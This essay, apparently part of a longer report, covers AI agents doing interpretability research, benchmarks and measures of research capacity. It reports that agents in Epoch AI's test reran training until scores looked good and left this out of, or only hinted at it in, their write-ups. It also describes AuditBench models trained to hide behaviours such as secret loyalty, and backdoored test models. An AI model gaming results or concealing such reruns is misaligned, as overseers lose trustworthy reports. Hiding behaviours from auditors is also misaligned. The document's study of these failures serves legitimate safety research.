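One of the agent's revised explanations beat the original one-pass label for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

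These percentages are much weaker evidence of improvement than they look, though, because each original label was compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the revisions would score highest 80% of the time by chance. Revisions for the same feature tend to be similar, which would lower that figure towards 50%. So GPT-4o mini's 64% may reflect chance alone, and even Claude's 83% is weak evidence of improvement.

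The agent also writes the texts that test its own hypothesis, so it may not notice that the hypothesis is too narrow. If a feature responds to all informal French, the hypothesis "informal French about computer problems" could do well on 12 French texts about computers and 12 English ones. To find the error, the agent would have to think of testing an informal French text about something else, such as cooking. A person can still read the agent's records to see which texts it tried and notice that this one is missing.

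### Finding the right feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI agents on a similar search. In each task, the agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, tax filing or the dosing of medicines, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder. Each agent did all 20 tasks three times.

The agent can submit up to 64 texts at once and see which features they activate most, or measure how strongly they activate particular candidate features. An agent looking for a feature for the Portuguese language should compare Portuguese texts with English texts about Portugal, because a feature for the country would activate on both. The agent can run as many experiments as it likes before submitting one feature.

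Tan and colleagues then compared that feature with one that human experts had selected. They measured how prominent each feature was on texts about the concept, how well it separated those texts from related and unrelated ones, and how much it steered the model's answers towards the concept.

| Measure | Expert's feature | Best agent | Weakest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 100.0 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 46.9 |
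| Separation from other texts | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 83.4 |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 20.5 |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 50.3 |

The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at separating a concept from its contrasts. The score is a rescaled AUROC, so a score of 92.9 means that about 96% of the time, the chosen feature ranked a random text about the concept above a random text that wasn't. The experts' features did so more than 99% of the time.

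The agents did much worse than the experts at steering. A language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expressed the concept. The steering score is how much a feature raised this rating above that of an unsteered answer or one steered with a random direction, whichever was higher. The best agent's features scored about 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features.

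Part of this gap may come from the benchmark's design. The agents could measure activations during their search but had no tool for testing steering, while some of the experts' features came from public presets already chosen for steering. Tan and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength for each agent's feature so that the text didn't degenerate too often, but kept the experts' original setting. A human who could only look at activations might have picked some of the same features as the agents. This fits the AxBench results, in which better-chosen features improved detection but not steering.

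The agents' mistakes in interpreting results are harder to blame on the benchmark. Tan and colleagues found that agents could design contrasts that ruled out misleading candidates but often misread the measurements. The agents also had trouble separating a concept from the format of its examples. For example, if every job posting an agent writes contains a bulleted list, a feature for bulleted lists will look like a good feature for job postings.

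Agents that did well on a general index of AI ability tended to do well here too, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Several newer models have come out since these tests, and they will therefore probably score higher. Their training data may also include more of the interpretability literature, which would make it harder to tell whether they are better researchers.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

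The most direct safety use for these agents is to investigate a model that may have a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench to test this, using 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to someone. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. Earlier studies had only a handful of such models, too few to tell whether a method worked in general or only in particular cases.

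Sheshadri and colleagues also built an auditing agent that can be given different tools. Having it investigate the same models with different tools shows how much each tool helps. This comparison matters for interpretability because an agent can audit a model without looking inside it, by holding hundreds of conversations with it and looking for patterns in the answers.

That baseline is hard to beat. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite a finding from the same year by Karvonen and colleagues that current tools for reading activations give interpretability agents no clear gain. One of those tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

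Conversation alone can do so well because a model can show a behaviour without admitting to it. A model that defers to users too readily, for example, will do so when a user says something false. Reading activations should help more when the behaviour almost never appears, such as when it needs a secret phrase that the auditor is unlikely to guess. It could therefore help a lot on a few models and still barely raise the average over many.

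The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, did help auditing agents. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons also helped an auditor. They compared each neuron in a model before and after extra training to find the ones behind a newly trained behaviour. Their test models included some with backdoors, which make a model misbehave when given a certain trigger, and some whose training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had led to bad behaviour more widely.

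These results don't contradict the survey, since the tools and tests were different. But in both favourable studies, the researchers tested a method they had developed or were arguing for, so an independent comparison would be more useful than another demonstration. Shone and Dunlap's method also needs a copy of the model from before the extra training. Auditors can often get one for an open-weight model, but for a commercial model they would have to ask the company.

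If an agent that only talks to a model finds as much as one that can inspect its internals, as the "no clear gain" result suggests, then a hundred more agents will add auditing capacity but not much use for interpretability. Better tools could change this, and a standard set of 56 models makes any improvement easier to detect.

### What people still do

Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that agents outperformed 28 experienced researchers at training models to do better on safety benchmarks. That work was alignment training, and interpretability researchers still disagree about what a good score would be in their field. If the measure is flawed, an agent that tries a thousand explanations will find one that scores well because of the flaw.

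People also chose the problem in all these studies, by picking the circuit, naming the concept or supplying the suspicious model. The feature finder came closest to choosing for itself, because it decides which features deserve attention after a user has named a topic. None of the studies tested whether an agent can tell that a topic isn't worth studying, a judgment that is one of the main things a beginner needs from a supervisor.

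The table sets out the evidence for each step of a project.

| Research step | What the studies show |
|---|---|
| Labelling neurons and features | Models have done this since 2023. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent corrected some bad labels, but its 64–83% win rate could be largely luck. |
| Running experiments | Agents can make thousands of tool calls unaided. In Khan and colleagues' tests, between 52% and 93% of code runs finished without an error, depending on the model. |
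| Forming hypotheses | This is a strength. The commercial models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations. |
| Judging evidence | This is the main weakness. Agents skipped causal tests, mistook correlation for cause and, as Tan and colleagues found, frequently misread measurements. |
| Choosing problems | None of these studies tested it. |

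## What counts as research capacity when agents do much of the work?

In January, a hypothetical group of five interpretability researchers starts using AI agents. By June, each researcher directs twenty agents that write code, run experiments overnight and draft the results. The group's headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE) are both still five, because they count only people. They are no longer a fair guide to how many experiments the group can run.

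Adding agents to the headcount is a poor way to measure research capacity, because a program may split the same job among twenty agents or two hundred without getting more done. Agents also can't yet do everything a researcher does. In tests, interpretability agents formed sensible hypotheses but often misjudged the evidence, so someone still has to check their conclusions.

### The work that agents don't speed up

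Computer designers met a similar problem when they built machines with many processors. Extra processors sped up only the parts of a program that could run side by side, and the rest took as long as before. **Amdahl's law**, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

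Suppose an interpretability project takes a researcher 100 hours: 80 for coding, experiments and plots, and 20 for choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, it takes 8 hours and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would take 20 hours, so it can't be sped up more than 5 times.

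| Share of the work that agents speed up (p) | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once agents are fast, the share of the job they can do matters more than further gains in speed. If they can do 80% of the job, making them 100 times as fast instead of 10 raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Keeping them at 10 times as fast but raising their share to 95% gives an overall speed-up of 6.9 times.

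The researcher can get close to five times their old output by starting another project while the agents work. Adding more agents can't raise output past that limit, because every project still needs 20 hours of the researcher's own time.

Those 20 hours may also grow. People who write their own code learn where it is likely to be wrong, and they learn less about this when an agent writes it. If checking the agents' work takes another 20 hours, the project takes 48 hours and the speed-up falls to about 2.1.

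With agents, someone who can choose good questions and judge the answers might now add nearly five times as many projects as before. A newcomer who would mainly have written code adds much less, since agents already do that. The marginal return from adding researchers can therefore rise for experienced people while it falls for beginners.

### What Anthropic has measured

The most detailed evidence on agents inside an AI company comes from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which sells the agents it describes. Its figures cover AI research and engineering in general, and none measures interpretability alone.

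In one project, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The score had a natural floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

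For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the real gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other, recovered 97%. They took 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour.

The comparison isn't quite even, since two people each working a 40-hour week would have put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment, so this is good evidence that agents can do most of a project when a computer can score each attempt. Interpretability researchers can rarely arrange that kind of scoring.

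In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with the model Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 4 is possible only if AI helps with at least 75% of the work, or about 83% if agents do that work ten times as fast.

Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at estimating such figures. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Ryan Greenblatt also doubts the poll's figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt guesses that even if AI made the staff work five times as fast, overall AI progress would only about double, since research also needs computing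 power.

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Amdahl's law alone can't explain this increase. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code they produced. They must have changed what they do, perhaps by writing code for things they would once have skipped.

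In July, METR (2026) published a note in which one researcher tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code raises research output. In the simplest version, people used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time sensibly, and output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the output. But if agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output only doubles. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

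Human reviewers had to check all that code, and they became a new bottleneck. Anthropic now also has an automated reviewer read each proposed change. This helps, but when the company tested the reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

### An outside estimate

Between August and October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis. The researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

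Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that power speeds up research too. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to

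labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI quadruples the effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power, progress becomes four times as fast. After allowing for the growth in computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

An interpretability group with a fixed computing budget should expect a smaller gain, unless its experiments are small.

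### Finished work that people rejected

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much less successful attempt at automated research. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch judged their success against a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

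Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. A more generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but its technique made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied existing methods. Two newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training still didn't match the paper's result, so the difficulty wasn't only a lack of ideas.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described this in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything carefully, which reduces the benefit of using agents.

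Agents did well in Anthropic's project and badly here because the problems were different, and so was the human work they were compared with. Anthropic compared its agents with what two researchers managed in about a week, while Epoch AI compared agents with a method that had worked well enough to become a paper. A typical week of human research would probably have compared poorly with that method too.

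Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about these case studies, argues that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show how counting completed projects can overestimate capacity. If agents finish projects ten times as fast but people accept them a tenth as often, the group produces no more accepted work than before.

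Agents have improved since then, though perhaps not enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. That is a serious weakness in a research assistant, especially if one agent has to judge another's results.

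Agents can also leave a group with more ideas than it can test. Anthropic reports that its employees' work with capable models has led to far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Interpretability experiments run on computers, and agents can carry out many of them, so researchers may be able to test a good share of their ideas. But whoever has to decide which results are true would then face a backlog.

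### Why a hundred copies aren't a hundred colleagues

Twenty agents that run on the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the model tends to treat a correlation as a cause, a second copy that checks the first copy's work may miss the error.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose n judges each estimate the chance that an explanation is right, all equally accurately, and the errors of any two judges have correlation c. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

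n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, a hundred agents are worth about 3.3 independent judges, and so are a thousand. People are not fully independent either, particularly if they learned from the same tutorials, but with a correlation of 0.05, a hundred of them would be worth about 17. These correlations are illustrative. A group could measure its own by giving several agents and several people the same set of claims, some of them false, and seeing how often they miss the same false ones.

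Shared blind spots matter less when a job needs no judgement. If a researcher has a list of 100 experiments and a reliable way to score them, 100 copies of a model can run one each, and it makes no difference that they think alike. The copies are much less useful for proposing the experiments or interpreting the scores. Using models from several developers might help somewhat, although those models learn from much of the same text.

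Agents that can see each other's work might also copy each other's bad practices. In an interpretability project, one agent might rerun an experiment until a feature looks meaningful, as the agents in Epoch AI's test reran their training. If it shares the result and a dozen others rerun their experiments in the same way, their matching results will look like independent replication.

The agents in Anthropic's safety project shared their findings, which presumably helped them avoid repeating each other's experiments. A group could get some of the benefits of both sharing and independence by letting most agents share everything while a few work alone and try to reproduce the main results.

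### Do agents ease the earlier limits?

Agents make supervision easier in some ways, because they can answer routine questions and sometimes give good advice about what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

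However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been improved. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten could have been improved, the models' suggestions would be better about 24% of the time overall. A senior researcher can often tell which suggestions to take, but a beginner may not be able to and would follow some bad ones.

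The bigger problem is the number of results to check. Suppose a supervisor has six hours a week and needs an hour to check a result properly, which is enough time for six results. If agents help newcomers bring twenty a week, the supervisor has to leave fourteen unchecked or spend only 18 minutes on each. Agents therefore make supervision scarcer unless they also make each check much faster, for example by producing a clear record of every experiment, including the failed ones.

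Newcomers may also talk to each other less. An Anthropic employee said that when people ask Claude for small favours, "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". Fellows at MATS learned a lot from their peers, and some of that learning probably began with small favours.

If people choose projects at random, much of the extra work that agents make possible may be duplication. Fifty people who each pick one of 50 easy projects will cover about 32 of them. If agents let each person do five, the group will do 250 projects and cover nearly all 50, which is five times the work for less than 1.6 times the coverage. People who ask the same model for ideas may overlap even more.

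Agents could also reduce duplication. One person can give 100 agents 100 different projects, whereas 100 independent researchers would have to agree on who does what. An agent can search the literature before starting, and concern about who gets the credit won't stop it from doing a planned replication. These advantages mostly exist within one organisation, though, because an agent at one company can't see unpublished work at another.

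Agents also add to the demand for computing power, because they run on GPUs and start experiments that need more. Mowshowitz, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. The $18,000 that Anthropic's agents used would nearly have bought an academic an A100 at the price Khandelwal and colleagues gave. Epoch AI's two models together used up to 6,000 GPU-hours, enough for 24 projects the size of the Gemma 2 2B planning study, without producing a useful invention.

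Agents may offset some of this demand by making research code more efficient. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. But beginners' code is often quite inefficient, so an academic group with four GPUs might be able to run a good deal more on them.

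Agents can't make up for a lack of access to a model's internals. Even a hundred agents outside Anthropic can't record Claude's activations, while researchers inside can set every agent they have to work on them. Agents could easily widen the gap between insiders and outsiders.

### What to count instead of heads

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. Headcount is still one of the measures. Chan and colleagues recommend using several together, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for.

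One of the simpler measures is the capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to things like computing power rather than people. If a group spends $1 million on staff and $250,000 on computing power, its capital share is 20%. If it then raises its computing budget to $1 million without hiring anyone, the share rises to 50%. Headcount would miss this change. But the capital share doesn't show whether the group spent the money on agents or on one very large experiment, so it also helps to know how the computing power is divided.

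Another measure is how researchers spend their time. If they used to spend 20 hours a week coding and now spend 20 hours reading agents' reports, checking has become the bottleneck, whatever the total output. Chan and colleagues also define an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to review, or narrow it by freeing people to do the reviewing. Their measures include looking back at how well reviewers caught errors, which takes more effort than counting staff but measures oversight much more directly.

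In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take, instead of collaborating with people. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

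An interpretability team could publish the same three numbers for its own work. Computing power is the easiest for outsiders to verify. The share of the work that AI leads is harder to verify, because someone has to judge who made each decision, and people who approve an agent's plan without much thought may still record it as their own.

To use Amdahl's law, a group also needs an estimate of p. As a first step for AI research in general, Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. A similar list for interpretability might include choosing a model component, designing a counterexample and deciding when to abandon a hypothesis. The group would have to weight each task by the hours it used to take, since automating ten small tasks may save less time than automating one large one.

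Even a correct figure for time saved can exaggerate what a group has gained. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If nobody would have paid for four years of it, its value was probably less than four years of an engineer's time. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created, because the two answers can differ.

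Here is how some of the candidates compare.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount or FTE | How much human time is available to choose questions and check results | It misses agents, experience and computing power. |
| Number of agents, or text they process | How heavily a group uses agents | Heavy use can produce nothing of value. |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Gains across the whole job | People tend to overestimate them. |
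| Capital share | Movement of spending from people to computing power | One large experiment can raise it. |
| How researchers spend their time | Where the bottleneck is | It doesn't measure the quality of the work. |
| Performance on a fixed task | What people and agents achieve together | One task may not resemble the rest of the job. |

For interpretability, I would add the number of findings that an experienced person has checked and found to hold up.

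Suppose one group's agents produce 200 findings in a year, of which people check 20 and confirm 15. Another group produces 60, checks 40 and confirms 32. The first group looks more than three times as productive, but other researchers can safely build on only 15 of its findings, compared with 32 of the second group's.

Performance on a fixed task is the most direct measure of what a group can do. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the models were assigned at random, the difference is less likely to reflect stronger researchers in the Fable 5 group.

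METR's design, which varied the model, could also vary the number of people. Researchers could randomly assign people to teams of two or four and have each team investigate the AuditBench models, which have known hidden behaviours, with the same agents and GPU-hours. If teams of two found ten hidden behaviours on average and teams of four found thirteen, doubling the people would have raised output by 30%, which implies a crowding exponent of about 0.38 for that task. Other teams of two could get twice the GPU-hours, and a funder could then compare each gain with its cost.

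## Do people in the field want more researchers to join it?

Nobody has run an experiment on interpretability teams to test whether more researchers means more progress, so people who advise newcomers rely on judgement. Some want many more researchers to join, and others want fewer. Neel Nanda, who has supervised about fifty newcomers, wants more talented people to join but would send anyone without a strong preference to another part of AI safety.

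### Too popular and still short of people

In an interview published in September 2025, Nanda told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he expected mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". Its puzzles strongly appeal to a certain kind of technical person, and it has better teaching materials than newer subjects such as AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they try to misbehave. Yet Nanda thinks far too few AI researchers work on safety of any kind, including interpretability.

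Both can be true. Suppose interpretability has 400 researchers and AI control has 100, the two fields are equally important, and each field's yearly output is the square root of its headcount (a crowding exponent λ of 0.5). Interpretability then produces 20 units a year and control produces 10. One more researcher would add 0.025 units a year in interpretability but 0.05 in control, so interpretability is too popular.

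Moving 150 people from interpretability to control, so that each field has 250, would raise total output by only about 5%, from 30 to 31.6. Doubling both fields and leaving the imbalance in place would raise it by 41%, to 42.4. Joining interpretability therefore raises the total if the person would otherwise work outside AI safety, but lowers it if they leave control to do so.

The person's skill at each kind of work also matters. In this example, someone who is twice as productive in interpretability as in control would contribute the same amount in either. Nanda expects he would be much less effective in another field, partly because interpretability experiments give quick feedback. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, doubted that many 20-year-olds are much better suited to one kind of safety research than another. Nanda had no trial data on this but thought the differences were large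 among the very best junior researchers.

Few beginners can know in advance whether they belong to that group. Nanda advises them to try several subjects and apply widely, because people are bad at judging where they fit. Nanda heads an interpretability team and would benefit from more applicants, so the advice to consider other subjects is more credible.

### What else the researcher could do

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) gives opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out, as one of the main reasons for wanting fewer junior researchers in the field. Segerie thought people could probably do better without interpretability at whatever they hoped to do with it. The alternatives included tests for dangerous capabilities, attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, and the technical work behind AI regulation.

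A commenter in a related discussion pointed out that funding was limited, and asked how much one more hour of interpretability research would add compared with an hour of other research. This is a better question than whether interpretability is useful. Another commenter replied that researchers can't simply switch to another kind of research, because people rarely do good work on problems that don't excite them.

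Segerie's figures suggest that interpretability was popular with newcomers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training course, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

The person who had run that ARENA course objected in the comments on Segerie's post that the projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, and that many students chose interpretability because they had spent time around people who did it. So the figures show what beginners practise on, which may not be what they work on later. Another commenter thought interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could work on productively.

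If so, the opportunity cost is small for a beginner's first few months, although the beginner takes up a supervisor's time. It is much larger for an experienced engineer who could build safety tests at an AI company. Segerie also thought opportunity costs were especially high for researchers at big labs.

The best reply to Segerie is that an opportunity cost depends on the value of the alternative. One commenter complained that the post listed other research directions without showing that they were worth more. Segerie agreed that the case for governance and coordination work was still missing. A commenter who defended interpretability because breakthroughs can't be foreseen still thought, given Segerie's figures, that people were "probably overweighting" it.

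*Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability* interprets Segerie as arguing that interpretability fails to make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of possible futures. That would be hard to show, but the opportunity cost argument doesn't depend on it. Interpretability could make AI noticeably safer and still be a worse use of a particular person's time than something else.

In a later review of the post, Segerie was more optimistic about interpretability but still stood by the post's advice on priorities. The added optimism came mainly from sparse autoencoders and from methods that read or adjust broad patterns in a model's activity. Sparse autoencoders then did badly in the 2025 comparisons, so that reason for optimism now looks weaker.

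### Whether the goal is worth pursuing

Adding people to a research programme that can't succeed is a waste, however few it has. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) come close to this view of interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and argue that large AI models are complex systems of the same general kind. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. Any summary would leave out the rare cases, where a model is often most dangerous.

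Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did a single task. They found components that seemed to be responsible, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want to scale it down, though they don't ask everyone to stop.

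They prefer a top-down approach that starts with patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. This is still interpretability in the broad sense, because it studies a model's internal activity. Their advice is therefore partly about which kind of interpretability a newcomer should do. Hendrycks has worked on these top-down methods, so he has some stake in the comparison.

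Nanda answered a similar objection by pointing out that biologists study cells even though bodies are large, and that chemotherapy works by targeting cells that divide quickly. The test-awareness result on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came later in 2025, also weakens the claim that interpretability has brought no return. But it supports the advice about methods, because Lindsey's team got it by subtracting one direction from the model's activity, which is closer to the top-down approach than to tracing circuits.

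Researchers also disagree about how complete an explanation has to be. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Nanda and sceptics, one sceptic estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model only about as good as GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% might therefore miss the abilities that make GPT-4 dangerous. Nanda replied that much of the safety-relevant difference probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails.

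This affects the value of an added researcher. If only a nearly complete explanation is useful, a hundred people who raise the explained share from 50% to 60% have produced nothing usable yet. If explaining the important part of one behaviour is enough, each might produce something useful. Even the sceptic thought mechanistic interpretability was "a reasonable bet to put some resources in".

A newer post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to judging interpretability by practical tasks, as Nanda's team now does. Interpretability methods take more resources than observing a model's behaviour, so the projects that survive may be those that beat simpler methods, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to getting the best result by any method. But DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving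 scores whose meaning it couldn't explain, so avoiding practical tests has risks too.

### How much time is left

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of AI models. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5–10 years, but thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Amodei asked rival companies to spend more on interpretability, encouraged neuroscientists to consider switching to it, and wrote that the field needed many more academic and independent researchers.

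Given those dates, hiring alone would probably not have produced the needed progress in time. If interpretability needs five to ten more years at its present pace but has only two, the field would have to progress 2.5 to 5 times as fast. That would take about 6 to 25 times as many people if λ is 0.5, or about 3.4 to 8.5 times as many if λ is 0.75. They would all need to be productive immediately, which newcomers are not.

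More time would help a lot. With λ at 0.5, the field would need only about 1.6 to 6.3 times as many people if it had four years instead of two. Amodei also supported export controls on advanced chips, partly because a lead of a year or two over China could give democracies time to work on interpretability.

Amodei thought that partial progress in the race would still help, because each advance makes it easier to find problems in a model. By that reasoning, added researchers could do some good even if the field never reached its full goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that an unworkable method won't start working because there is a deadline.

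A short deadline also favours experienced people. A beginner who needs a year of training can contribute for one year of a two-year period, but for nine years of a ten-year one. A company that expects very powerful AI soon might do better to recruit an experienced machine learning engineer, or to give its current team more computing power.

AI assistance could also change how much additional researchers would help. Nanda expected it to speed up interpretability at least as much as many other kinds of AI research, because many interpretability projects need little computing power and only short pieces of code written from scratch. In July 2025, Nanda also thought that language models helped newcomers more than experts. Nanda's latest group of MATS fellows had been notably more productive than earlier ones, though they may have been unusually good. Teichman's interviewees, however, reported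 that senior software engineers gained more from AI than junior ones.

All four positions date from 2025 or earlier, before research groups had tested agents that run thousands of interpretability experiments. Someone who wanted more people in 2025 might now want more agents, or more people who can check the agents' work.

Anthropic's priorities have changed since Amodei's essay. In April 2025 the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but its interpretability team has since put more effort into work with nearer-term safety benefits. The change fits Amodei's sense of urgency, but it also suggests that a complete scan of a model was not close.

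### What employers and researchers have done

Hiring is one sign of whether organisations want more interpretability researchers. In his essay, Amodei advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and mentioned the company's investments in interpretability start-ups. A few months later, Nanda recommended Anthropic, OpenAI, Transluce, Goodfire and several university groups to people looking for work, and thought the DeepMind team might hire in 2026.

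Goodfire had recently raised $50 million, and Nanda was "baffled" that an interpretability start-up without a product could do this. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, $50 million would pay for 100 researcher-years. McAleese counted only 122 full-time equivalents across all interpretability organisations. But investors hope for a profitable product, and a researcher who helps build one may or may not make AI safer.

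A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* suggested that before a research direction has produced good concrete results, an AI lab may invest in it because it appeals to the lab's research leaders or because good people happen to be available. A new team at one company is therefore weak evidence that its managers compared interpretability with the alternatives and found it better.

Even with open jobs, the field may not be able to use every applicant, because newcomers need mentors. In 2023, Segerie reported that the interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and that some people who didn't get in lost motivation.

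Researchers show their preferences by moving into or out of the field. Segerie noted that the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly moved away from interpretability by 2023, and suspected that Redwood had found other methods more useful. In the same period, new interpretability teams became active at Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI.

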